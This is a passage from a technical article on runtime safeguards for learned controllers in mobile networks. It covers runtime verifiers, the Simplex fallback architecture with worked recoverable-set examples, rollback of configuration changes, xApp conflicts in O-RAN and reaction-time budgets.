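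*Hydra* (Renganathan, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) checks every packet inside the switches. Each packet collects data about its route as it travels, and the last switch tests that data against the rule, then forwards, reports or drops the packet. If a packet has strayed from one customer's network towards another's, the last switch drops it before delivery. A test on real hardware with all the checkers running showed no statistically significant increase in delay, although the load was far below what the switches can carry.

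Hydra is a pre-execution check on packet delivery, but a reactive safeguard against the command that set up the faulty route, because it deals with the consequences after that command has taken effect.

Hydra detected and reported a bug in Aether, an open-source platform for private 4G and 5G networks, but could not fix it. An operator had allowed a group of devices to use one port, and later widened the rule to two ports and raised its priority. When a second device joined under the new rule, an entry in a shared table changed, and the switches began to drop permitted traffic from the first device. A checker in the last switch can drop a packet that should not get through, but it cannot deliver one that the network has already dropped. It also cannot prevent a collision on the radio channel, which ruins both transmissions before any packet reaches a switch.

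*NetChecker* (Yao, Tian and Hu, 2025) also translates rules into code that runs inside the packet-processing program. It both detects and locates errors in real time, which is useful because a verdict of "violated" shows which rule was broken but not which command was faulty.

### Where written rules fail

A monitor does not flag harm that no written rule covers. For example, one rule for the Azure gateway required idle connections to time out after four minutes, and Aragog found a single violation in an older version of the software. It was a harmless, brief disagreement between machines, of a kind the gateway's designers had accepted in return for speed. But investigating it prompted Yaseen and colleagues to check another rule, that the gateway must not start the idle timer on an active connection. In a newer version, Aragog found 29,964 violations of that rule in half an hour of traffic.

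Engineers write rules for the failures they can imagine, but a learned controller may fail in other ways. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify, and attribute it partly to environments too complex to describe in full.

Even when a rule exists, it can be wrong. Under the delay rule, a slice could repeatedly exceed its limit for three reports and then meet it for one. Three quarters of its reports would be bad, but the monitor would never report a violation. The 20-millisecond limit could also be wrong. If the application needs 15, the monitor will check the rule accurately but still accept delays between 15 and 20 milliseconds, which are too long for the application.

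The choice of language affects how likely such mistakes are. Renganathan and colleagues rejected formal logic for Hydra partly because they doubted network operators would like or use it, and instead designed a language closer to an ordinary programming language. They acknowledge checkers can have bugs too, and rely on the same bug being unlikely to occur in both the checker and the code it checks.

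Late and missing events cause errors even when the rule is right. Suppose three reports in a row are over the limit, the fourth is within it, and the fifth is over it again. This sequence obeys the delay rule. But if the fourth report is lost or arrives after the fifth, the monitor counts four bad reports in a row and raises a false alarm. A late report can also hide a real violation.

Aragog handles this by timestamping events with closely synchronised clocks, holding each one for a fixed time and sorting them before it applies the rule. The wait adds delay to every verdict. If an event arrives too late to be sorted, Aragog notifies the operator afterwards that an alert may have been false. This works for a person reading alerts, but less well if the alert has already caused a fallback controller to take over.

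Theorists have looked for more general answers. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts, including "undefined", for a monitor that cannot observe everything, so that missing information need not be treated as evidence that a rule was kept or broken. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines verdicts that do not depend on the order of independent events, though the monitors can become extremely large. This approach would not help with the delay rule, which depends on the order of the reports.

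Finally, a correct rule can become wrong when the network changes. "Within three reports" means 300 milliseconds as long as reports come ten times a second. If the operator later cuts them to one a second to save capacity, the same automaton allows three seconds, and its output does not show the difference. The emergency-call rule depends on a list of which cells cover which places. If a neighbouring cell closes for repairs and nobody updates the list, the monitor will treat the last working cell as one of two and raise no alarm when the controller switches it off. Rueß and Burton also warn that operating conditions can shift towards cases that nobody considered during design. Operators can turn some of these assumptions into rules, such as "a report arrives every 100 milliseconds", and monitor those as well, but someone has to notice the assumptions first.

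## Fallback controllers that take over from the learned one

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. In the example cell, the simple program that lets devices take turns could do so by taking over from the learned controller. The Simplex architecture is a standard design for such takeovers. Under ideal conditions, it keeps a system within its limits however badly the learned controller performs. One of those conditions is that the fallback controller can handle any situation in which it takes over.

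### The Simplex architecture

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while the system is running. They demonstrated it on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of its designers, set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

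Sorting is a simple example. A fast but unproven program sorts a list first. If the result is out of order, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts it again. The output is always right, without any proof about the fast program.

A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because its effect depends on the state of the system and on what happens next. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still rescue the system. It has three parts:

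- a learned or otherwise unverified controller, which normally runs the system;
- a simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The Simplex literature calls the learned controller the advanced controller, the fallback the baseline controller, and the component that switches between them the decision module. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need verification, so the design appeals to anyone who wants to use a neural network too complicated to verify.

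### Safe, recoverable and already lost

The monitor must determine whether the fallback can still prevent an unsafe outcome. For example, a ground rover's fallback might brake as hard as possible. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the stopping distance of a rover with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* as *v*²/2*a*. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres, so a rover heading towards a wall 1.5 metres away will hit it even if the fallback takes over immediately.

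A network can get into the same position. Suppose *x* is the load in a cell above its target, on a scale where 1 means overload. When a busy cell drops transmissions, devices send them again, which adds more load. Say this makes *x* grow by half at every step, and that the fallback controller can remove at most 0.3 per step by refusing new sessions. While the fallback is in charge, the load follows

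*x*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, 1.5*x*ₜ − 0.3).

A load of 0.5 falls to 0.45, 0.38, 0.26, 0.09 and then 0. A load of 0.8 rises to 0.9 and then to 1.05, which is overload, even though it started within the limits and the fallback removed as much load as it could. The threshold is 0.6, where the load grows by exactly the 0.3 that the fallback removes.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) makes this precise by defining three sets of states for mobile networks. The table shows how they apply to the example.

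| Set | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set *S* | states that satisfy the stated limits | *x* below 1 |
| Recoverable set *R* | states from which the fallback can restore normal operation without leaving *S* | *x* below 0.6 |
| Trigger set *T* | states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge | *x* up to 0.3 |

*T* must lie inside *R*, and *R* lies inside *S*. *R* and *S* can be equal if the fallback is strong enough. In the example, a fallback that could remove more than 0.5 per step could recover from any load below 1. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more power over the network than the learned controller, since otherwise it could not undo what the learned controller did.

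According to Al-Eryani, engineers often confuse *R* with *S*. If a monitor then waits until the cell is close to overload, the fallback takes over too late to prevent it.

### The guarantee

Suppose the worst command from the learned controller adds at most 0.1 to the load, on top of the growth by half. From a load of 0.3, the next load is then at most 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is below 0.6. This is why the trigger set in the example stops at 0.3. If it extended to 0.5, a single bad command could take the load to 0.85, beyond recovery, before the monitor switched to the fallback controller.

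The guarantee holds if

1. the system starts in *T*;
2. every action the learned controller can take in *T* leads to a state in *R*;
3. the fallback, starting anywhere in *R*, stays in *R*;
4. the monitor knows the exact state at every step, and a switch takes effect before the next action.

The system then never leaves *S*. At each step it is either in *T*, where the second condition keeps the next state in *R*, or in the rest of *R*, where the fallback is active and the third condition keeps the next state in *R*. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it holds whether the policy is good, broken or controlled by an attacker. If switching took longer, the trigger set would have to be smaller.

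The monitor in this example looks only at the current state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as a common method. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts, and the monitor switches controllers when the state leaves the smaller set. Phan and colleagues list two other methods. The monitor can simulate one step with the proposed command, or it can compute every state the system could reach within one step. It then switches if the result lies outside *R*.

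These last two methods check a command before it executes, whereas a Simplex monitor that looks only at the state is a reactive safeguard. It can stop an overload that builds up over several steps, but not a command that breaks a limit immediately.

### The fallback has limits too

The third condition is a claim about the fallback that somebody has to prove. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many papers for assuming a verified fallback, since without verification all the promised guarantees are lost. Even a simple fallback needs this proof. For example, letting devices take turns transmitting might be too slow in a cell with thirty devices and an alarm sensor that must transmit every 50 milliseconds.

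The software that computes *R* usually approximates it, leaving out some recoverable states so that it never includes an unrecoverable one. As a result, the monitor sometimes switches to the fallback when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by doing some of the proofs during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the known recoverable set, the fallback takes over, and a program tries to prove that the fallback could have recovered from the state the command would have led to. If the program succeeds, it adds that state to the set, and the monitor will not intervene there next time. If it fails, it searches for a short series of commands that would lead back to the known set.

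*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* also moves part of the computation to runtime. In a simulation where the controller must keep a pendulum upright, the verifiable region was more than twice as large as with an earlier approach. The computation ran on small embedded processors.

A proof applies only to the system the engineers modelled. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, after which the original Simplex design may no longer work. In a mobile network, the loss of a neighbouring cell could change the system's behaviour by sending that cell's users to the remaining cells.

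Extra load has a similar effect in the example. If new users add 0.1 to the load at every step, the fallback's net reduction falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the boundary of the recoverable set drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If they add 0.3, the boundary reaches 0, leaving no state from which the fallback can recover. The trigger set at 0.3 would then be useless, even though the monitor and the fallback would be working as before.

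Al-Eryani tested this kind of failure in a simulation of several cells, where sessions arrive at random and a full cell blocks new ones. An attacker's devices placed real extra load on one cell, so the monitor measured the true state throughout and switched correctly. The fallback kept the network in the safe set with up to 2.0 additional sessions per period, but not with 5.0, so the limit for this simulated network lies between the two. A football crowd could presumably have the same effect.

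Recovery can also be too slow. In the example without extra users, the fallback needs eleven steps to restore the target from a load of 0.59, compared with five from 0.5. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for setting no real-time deadline for the correction. A service that can't wait eleven steps needs a smaller recoverable set than the definition alone gives.

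### Handing control back

Phan and colleagues write that in the traditional version of Simplex, the fallback stays in control forever once it has taken over. This is safe, but an operator who installed a learned controller to save capacity loses that benefit after the controller's first mistake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control once the system is safe and stable.

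Returning control too soon causes repeated switching. Suppose the learned controller in the example always adds 0.1, and the monitor returns control as soon as the load is back at 0.3 or less. The learned controller then acts for one step and pushes the load out of the trigger set. The fallback takes one to five steps to bring the load back, and the cycle starts again. The guarantee holds because the load never reaches 0.6, but the load never settles at its target.

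The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If the monitor in the example returns control only once the load is back at its target, the learned controller acts for three steps and the fallback for four. This slows the cycle, but it continues as long as the learned controller keeps making the same mistake.

Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions for returning control to the learned controller. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the state is a set distance from the switching boundary. They also retrain the learned controller while the fallback is running. The learned controller still proposes commands, but these run only in a simulation, and it receives a penalty for any that would have led outside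 the recoverable set.

A learned controller can come to depend on a fallback that corrects it without penalising it. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing each dangerous command with the fallback's command and learning from the replacement. They trained others by penalising the dangerous command and ending the run safely. After a million training steps, they tested all the controllers from the same 1,000 random starting states. The controllers trained on replacements proposed a dangerous command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. If a controller has come to depend on its fallback in this way, removing the fallback would be a bad idea even after a long period without accidents.

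Networks have another source of repeated switching because several controllers often change related settings. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, describe how programs for handovers, load balancing and energy saving can keep undoing each other's changes, which increases signalling and degrades service. They consider formal proofs of stability difficult in O-RAN, so they instead limit how often and how far a program may change settings, and in how many cells. They also use a simulated copy of the network to prepare tested fallbacks for rare events such as flash crowds, which saves time in an emergency provided the copy still resembles the network.

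### A learned slicing system with a rule-based fallback

*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) learns how much radio capacity, bandwidth and computing power to give each network slice, and it keeps learning while it serves users. Its fallback is a set of rules based on measurements of how much each slice needs at each level of traffic. The rules met every slice's requirements in tests, but they used 52% of the resources on average, compared with 20% for the fully trained system.

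They tested the system on real 4G and 5G equipment with three smartphones and three slices, for augmented reality, video streaming and remote control of devices. The system makes 96 decisions per simulated day, one for every 15 minutes of network time. After each decision, each slice gets a cost between 0 and 1 that measures how far its service fell short. For example, a video slice that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. A slice violates its agreement if its average cost over the day exceeds 5%, so its total cost for the day can be at most 96 × 0.05 = 4.8.

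Before each decision, the monitor estimates what the day would cost if the fallback took over now. It hands over control for the rest of the day if

cost so far + *μ* + *ησ* ≥ 4.8,

where *μ* is the predicted cost of the fallback for the remaining decisions, *σ* is the uncertainty of that prediction and *η* sets how cautious the monitor is. Suppose *μ* is 1, *σ* is 0.5 and *η* is 2. The monitor then leaves the learned controller in charge at a cost so far of 2.5, because the sum is 4.5, but switches at 3, when it is 5. The states in which the sum stays below 4.8 form a trigger set, although a neural network estimates its boundary and nobody has proved that the estimate is right.

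Liu and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives during learning.

| When the fallback takes over | Average resource use | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| when the prediction reaches the limit | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| only after the actual cost has passed the limit | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| never | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| when the prediction reaches the limit, with large random errors added to the prediction | 52.91% | 1.03% |

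The purely reactive safeguard in the second row reduced violations by almost nine tenths compared with having no fallback. Ibrahim and Nordin's assertion about reduced severity lacked this kind of evidence. But the safeguard could not prevent every violation. Costs are never negative, so a slice that has used up its allowance cannot recover any of it that day, and switching to the fallback at that point only limits the excess. Predicting the violation reduced the average by another four fifths.

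In the last row, random errors in the monitor made the system use about as many resources as the rules alone, which suggests that the fallback was in charge most of the time. Yet violations were three times as high as with the crude rule that waits for the limit. Prediction also failed occasionally without added errors. When the network reached a state that the monitor had not seen before, the fallback sometimes took over late, and the slice went slightly over its limit.

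A fallback also can't allocate capacity that the cell doesn't have. The system had no violations on 5G but an average of 0.66% on 4G. Liu and colleagues attribute the 4G violations to bandwidth too limited for peak traffic.

A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022), reports violations of up to 15% without the switch to the fallback and about 1% with it. Its monitor predicts whether the learned controller's current action would break the agreement, so it can intervene before the action is executed. Both systems treat safety as a daily or statistical target. A slice can perform badly for 15 minutes and still meet the 5% average, which may be acceptable for video but not for an alarm.

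### Fallback in phones and base stations

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has included fallback in its plans for AI on the radio link. One use of AI there is choosing among the narrow beams a base station can point at a phone. Conventionally, the phone measures the beams and reports the strongest. A learned program can save time by measuring only a few and predicting which of the others is best.

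3GPP's technical report on machine learning for the air interface (2024) treats falling back to the conventional method as a basic operation, alongside activating, deactivating and switching a learned function. The network or the phone can decide to fall back by comparing predictions with later measurements, tracking overall performance such as throughput, or checking whether the inputs still resemble the training data. The first two methods detect a problem only after the phone has been using a poor radio beam. The harm is usually slower service, so a reactive fallback is reasonable here.

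Inside the base station, a learned program can also fail by being late. O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026), in *The OCUDU dApp Platform*, describe a system for running dApps in an open-source 5G base station. For scheduling, the conventional program makes its decision first. The dApp then has 100 microseconds to suggest changes, and the response to a delay depends on when the base station notices it:

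- if too little time remains before the call, it skips the dApp;
- if the answer comes back late or invalid, it discards the answer;
- if it has already applied the answer when the deadline passes, it rolls the changes back.

The conventional decision stands in all three cases. After eight failures or missed deadlines in a row, a circuit breaker shuts the dApp out until an operator tests it again. Requiring an operator also prevents repeated switching but leaves the dApp idle for longer.

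A learned receiver reconstructs data from the incoming radio signal. If it cannot start, the conventional receiver takes over. But if it starts and finishes late, the base station still uses the result, because it has already committed to the learned receiver for that transmission. The base station records each delay and opens the breaker after eight late results in a row, so it can use all eight before the fallback takes over. A learned receiver that alternated between late and on-time results would never open the breaker.

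O'Shea and colleagues ran several dApps together on a live cell with real handsets, and the fallback never took over. This is good evidence that the dApps can meet their deadlines, but little evidence of how well the fallback works. The base station checks that each suggestion is within the range the operator allows, but a harmful suggestion within that range can still take effect if it arrives on time.

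### When the protective response does harm

A fallback also changes the network, and the change can make an emergency worse. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, head of infrastructure at Facebook (now Meta), explained the causes the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*. No learned controller was involved. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command accidentally disconnected the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it, but a bug let it through.

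An automatic protective response then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, were at smaller sites closer to users. Each site advertised routes that the rest of the internet used to reach it. If a site lost contact with the data centres, it was programmed to treat its own connection as unhealthy and withdraw its routes. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because users then go to another. But with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew its routes, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

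The apps would have had serious problems anyway, because the data centres were cut off. But the loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate and repair such faults. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security measures slowed them further.

Learned network controllers could have the same problem if many of them fell back at once. The rules in OnSlicing used about two and a half times as many resources as the trained system. An operator who sold the saved capacity to other customers could cope with one slice falling back, but a software fault that affected every slice might leave too little capacity for any of them. Testing each fallback separately would not reveal this shortage.

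Returning to normal was risky for Facebook as well. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and Janardhan writes that a sudden return could have endangered electrical systems, and that the surge in traffic could have caused new crashes. Engineers therefore brought services back gradually, using experience from earlier drills in which they had taken a data centre or an entire region offline.

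## Undoing changes after performance falls

Unlike switching to a fallback controller, rollback usually leaves the learned controller running and undoes one of its changes. The operator has to know which change to undo, and the old setting has to suit the network as it is now. Rollback is therefore not necessarily safer than switching controllers, even though the network has already run with the old setting.

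### From a change to its reversal

Suppose a program tilts a cell's antenna two degrees further down, and calls at the edge of the cell begin to drop. Rolling back the change then takes six steps.

1. Record: before the change, the system saves the old tilt, the time and the name of the program that requested the new one.
2. Watch: it collects KPIs from the cell and its neighbours.
3. Detect: an anomaly detector raises an alarm when the KPIs fall too far below normal.
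4. Attribute: the system searches its records for a change that could explain the fall.
5. Restore: it sends the old tilt to the antenna.
6. Check: it watches the KPIs again to see whether they recover.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a current version, in which AI agents repair network faults. The system copies a device's configuration before changing it and automatically restores the copy if later checks fail.

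Mobile networks had rollback before O-RAN. In the self-organizing networks of the 4G era, separate programs adjusted antennas, transmission power and handovers. A coordinator rejected conflicting requests, but *A graph coloring approach for scheduling undo actions in self-organizing networks* (2015) notes that the coordinator considered only known conflicts and did not observe the effects of the changes it approved. Researchers therefore added a verifier to check those effects afterwards.

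Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, explain how long such a verifier should wait. A program that improves coverage may try several antenna tilts before it finds a good one, and performance can dip along the way. A verifier that reacts to the first dip will undo the change and leave the cell with a mediocre setting. If it waits longer, more changes accumulate, and it is harder to tell which one caused the fall.

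One solution is a running average that gives more weight to very bad reports. The verifier considers undoing changes when this average falls below −1.75. If a cell has been performing normally, one report two standard deviations below normal brings the average to −1.6, and a second brings it to −1.92. In a simulation with 32 cells, waiting for more than one such report let the programs finish their work, and performance ended up better than with two earlier methods. But the verifier began assessing the changes only after three simulated rounds of 100 minutes each, so any harm could last five hours before it acted.

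### Finding the change to blame

Suppose a setting is changed in each of two cells, and a neighbour they share starts to perform badly. Either change could be the cause, or both, or neither. The verifier can undo one, wait for new measurements and then undo the other if necessary, but users have poor service in the meantime. If it undoes both at once, it may reverse a useful change.

This problem grows with the number of changes. In *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues show a plan for a real 4G network that scheduled 166 undo actions for a single time slot. They warn that with so many undo actions waiting, the verifier is more likely to undo harmless changes if cells are also switching on or off.

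People are also slow to trace a fault to its cause. *Astragalus* (2026) reports that automatic checks of one provider's network mostly finish within 3 minutes, but that operators took more than 10 minutes to locate and repair the fault in 45.8% of incidents, and 5 hours in the worst case. Learned controllers could make faults harder to trace, because how network control programs make decisions is often opaque to the rest of the system (Adamczyk, 2023, *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers*).

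### When xApps conflict

Sometimes no single command is at fault, because two xApps issue commands that are reasonable separately but clash. O-RAN's specifications distinguish three types of conflict, which Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, illustrate with examples:

- In a direct conflict, two xApps change the same setting. One assigns a user to a cell, and right afterwards another assigns the same user to a different cell.
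- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same part of the network's behaviour. One tilts an antenna while another changes the offset that decides when phones move to the next cell. Both commands shift the boundary between the cells, which may then swing back and forth.
- In an implicit conflict, the connection is hard to observe. One xApp maximises service quality for a group of users while another minimises handovers, and they disrupt each other in ways that nobody can easily deduce from their settings.

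*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says the specifications make the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) treats a conflict as indirect if someone can observe how the settings depend on each other, and as implicit if nobody can.

This difference determines when a safeguard can act. Adamczyk and Kliks propose a component that receives every xApp command before it reaches the network. It finds direct conflicts by checking whether another command for the same setting is still in force. It finds indirect conflicts by looking up the setting's group and checking for recent commands to other settings in that group. Both checks need only the command and stored records, so the component can block a conflicting command before it executes.

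An implicit conflict has no group to look up, so detection "can only work reactively". A monitor must first report a fall in a KPI. The component then searches for recent commands that correlate with the fall and adds one to a counter for each. It reports a conflict only when a counter passes a threshold, so users may experience several falls in performance before the system acts on the commands responsible.

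Once the operator knows that two settings interact, however, the operator can group them, and the component can catch the next clash in advance. Brach del Prever and colleagues try to find such interactions before deployment by running xApps in a test environment and comparing their behaviour statistically. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a later system, GRAPHICA, that predicts all three types of conflict and identifies the xApp at the root of each. So "only reactively" applies just to the implicit conflicts that testing misses. There will probably be some, because Brach del Prever and colleagues find that two xApps can clash badly under some conditions and hardly at all under others.

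### From simulation to test beds

Adamczyk and Kliks tested their design in a simulation with 19 base stations, 380 moving users and two xApps, one for handovers and one for balancing load. They ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds and ignored the first 150. When the handover xApp took priority in conflicts, handovers fell by over 7%, but the network blocked more calls. When the load-balancing xApp took priority, blocked calls fell by over 7%, but handovers and lost radio connections increased. The simulation was an early demonstration that resolving conflicts helps, though with a trade-off. It did not include detection of implicit conflicts, so it provides no evidence about the reactive part of the design.

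Test-bed experiments have since shown that conflicts between xApps can degrade network performance. Brach del Prever and colleagues ran an xApp that maximises throughput alongside one that saves energy, and the allocation oscillated. Throughput fell to about half of what the throughput xApp achieved alone, and the network used more spectrum than it did with only the energy-saving xApp.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, used a real radio and five ordinary smartphones. One xApp divided the cell's capacity among three slices, while three copies of a second xApp each guaranteed one phone 40% of the cell. These guarantees add up to 120%, so conflicts were certain. In 17 minutes the detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 that it labelled implicit because a slice's share kept changing. Sinha and colleagues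 could not establish that the xApps caused those 11, since fluctuating traffic can produce the same pattern. They also left conflict resolution switched off and did not measure the effects on users. The two earlier test-bed studies they list, one co-authored by Adamczyk and Kliks, mitigated only direct conflicts.

After detecting a conflict, a system must still decide whether to intervene. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulate one xApp that raises transmission power for coverage and another that cuts it to save energy. When their system detects a conflict, it predicts the signal strength and either lets the commands through, holds back power cuts for up to a second, or changes the commands. In one run it changed 280 of 400 batches of commands, 30% fewer than a rule that always favoured coverage, and delayed another 101. Signal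 strength was below the operator's limit at 58.2% of decisions, compared with 78.5% under that rule and 92.8% without intervention. In 30 cases, even blocking every power cut could not meet the limit. Wadud and colleagues call their method reactive because it acts after a conflict has been detected, but it is also a pre-execution check because it filters the next commands before they reach the base station. The signal is often already too weak when this filtering starts.

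### When the old setting no longer helps

Even with a correct record of changes, the verifier can undo a harmless change if something else in the network has changed. Tsvetkov and colleagues give the example of a cell that switches off to save energy. Its neighbours may then look abnormal, and the verifier may undo a recent change there that did no harm. A crowd leaving a stadium can have the same effect. Restoring an old setting will not reduce the crowd's demand on the network, but switching on another cell may help.

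The old setting can also depend on other settings that have since changed. In Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa's simulation, one program adjusted antenna tilts, and another then adjusted the handover offsets. If the verifier restored only the tilts, the network would have old tilts with new offsets, which may never have been used together.

Restoring an earlier version of a learned program carries a similar risk. *RANPilot* (2026) reports that AI functions in mobile networks performed worse after routine reconfigurations, because their training had not prepared them for the sudden change in data. A version that worked well last month could therefore fail if engineers have reconfigured the network since.

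Rollback cannot reverse some harms, such as the loss of an urgent message when two devices clash. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in general and recommends identifying irreversible actions in advance and controlling them more strictly.

### Acting before the effect is visible

A system that corrects changes too quickly can cause a new problem. Suppose a slice needs 26 blocks of spectrum and has 22. Every 5 seconds, a controller adds 2 blocks if the measurements show too few, or removes 2 if they show too many. But the measurements are 7 seconds old. The table compares this controller with one that waits at least 8 seconds between changes.

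| Time | No hold: blocks reflected in measurements | No hold: blocks after decision | 8 s hold: blocks reflected in measurements | 8 s hold: blocks after decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| 5 s | 22 | 26 | 22 | 24 (must wait) |
| 10 s | 24 | 28 | 24 | 26 |
| 15 s | 26 | 28 | 24 | 26 (must wait) |
| 20 s | 28 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 25 s | 28 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| 30 s | 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 |

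Without the hold, the controller reaches the right value after 5 seconds but keeps adding because the measurements do not yet reflect its latest changes. It later overshoots in the other direction for the same reason and keeps swinging between 24 and 28. With the hold, the controller bases each change on measurements that reflect the previous one, so it stops at 26.

These delays come from *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), which ran two rule-based rApps on a working 5G software system with a simulated radio. One gave a slice more spectrum when the slice's delay was too long, and the other lowered a cap on the cell's total spectrum when too much was idle. Applying a change took a median of 264.7 milliseconds, but the rApps acted only every 5 seconds and measurement took about another second, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimated the whole loop at about 7 seconds. They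 then added an arbiter that checks each proposed change before it takes effect and rejects those that would break capacity limits, are too small to matter, or affect a setting changed within the past 8 seconds.

With the arbiter, the average swing in the cap after the first 40 seconds fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. The hold may not have caused much of this drop, since only 11 of the 548 proposals that the arbiter rejected came too soon, while the other 537 broke the capacity limits. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also never ran the energy-saving rApp alone, so some of the original swing may have been its ordinary response to traffic. Their proof sketch implies lasting swings of at least 4 blocks with these delays, but when they raised the traffic a second time without the arbiter, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. The protected slice did not benefit from the arbiter. It exceeded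 its delay limit in 92.9% of measurement periods with the arbiter and 84.5% without it, though the simulated radio was noisy throughout.

The hold also delays corrections. If the arbiter admits a harmful change, nobody can reverse it through the arbiter for 8 seconds, during which the controller in the example cell would execute 800 schedules. Adamczyk describes a "cooldown" that avoids part of this problem by blocking only the lower-priority application and leaving the higher-priority one free to act. But the higher-priority application can still overshoot if it acts again before it can observe the effect of its last change.

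## Reaction time and the harm done before intervention

Every reactive safeguard leaves the learned controller in control for some time after its first harmful command, though an arbiter that blocks reversals for 8 seconds is an extreme case. The harm done in that time depends partly on how long the delay lasts and partly on what people are using the network for.

### Where the time goes

Reaction time runs from the moment a harmful command executes to the moment the intervention takes effect. It has five parts:

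reaction time = wait for a report + detection + decision + delivery + effect.

Detection time here means any further time the monitor needs after the first report to gather enough evidence for an alarm. The last part of the reaction time includes any time the radio equipment spends finishing schedules it has already accepted.

The example cell has a new schedule every 10 milliseconds and a new report every 100 milliseconds. Suppose that decision, delivery and effect take 50 milliseconds in total. The table compares a runtime verifier, with a rule that a single bad report can violate, and the CUSUM detector, which needs about 28 reports to detect a moderate fault.

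| Part of the reaction time | Rule broken in one report | Statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first report | up to 100 ms | up to 100 ms |
| Detection (further reports) | none | about 2,700 ms |
| Decision, delivery and effect | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Total | up to 150 ms | about 2,850 ms |
| Schedules executed meanwhile | up to 15 | about 285 |

If the harmful schedule happens to execute just before a report, the verifier's total falls to little more than 50 milliseconds. The detector's total is an average, so some faults will last longer.

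Sending reports every 10 milliseconds would cut the verifier's worst-case reaction time from 150 milliseconds to 60. The statistical detector needs faster detection, because even an instant switch to the fallback would shorten its total reaction time by less than 2%.

### Reaction times in recent experiments

The assumed 50 milliseconds is within the range that engineers plan for. *RIS Control through the Lens of Stochastic Network Calculus* (2026), a design for controlling panels that reflect radio signals, allows an estimated 30 to 150 milliseconds for an xApp to run and its decision to take effect. Experiments have produced both shorter and longer times.

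*Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026) studies networks that also use their radio signals to sense objects, and it describes one of the fastest loops. A dApp sent reports to an xApp every 10 milliseconds, and the xApp sent commands back. Over about 35,000 samples, the median loop took 4.6 milliseconds, with 3.9 for the report and 0.7 for the command. One report in twenty took more than 10.2 milliseconds. A safeguard would also need time to recognise a fault.

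*xAppGen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes xApps from plain-language instructions. On a test network, one kind of anomaly-detection xApp took about 20 to 110 milliseconds to receive a report, run its model and carry out the resulting policy, and another kind took about 55 to 90 milliseconds.

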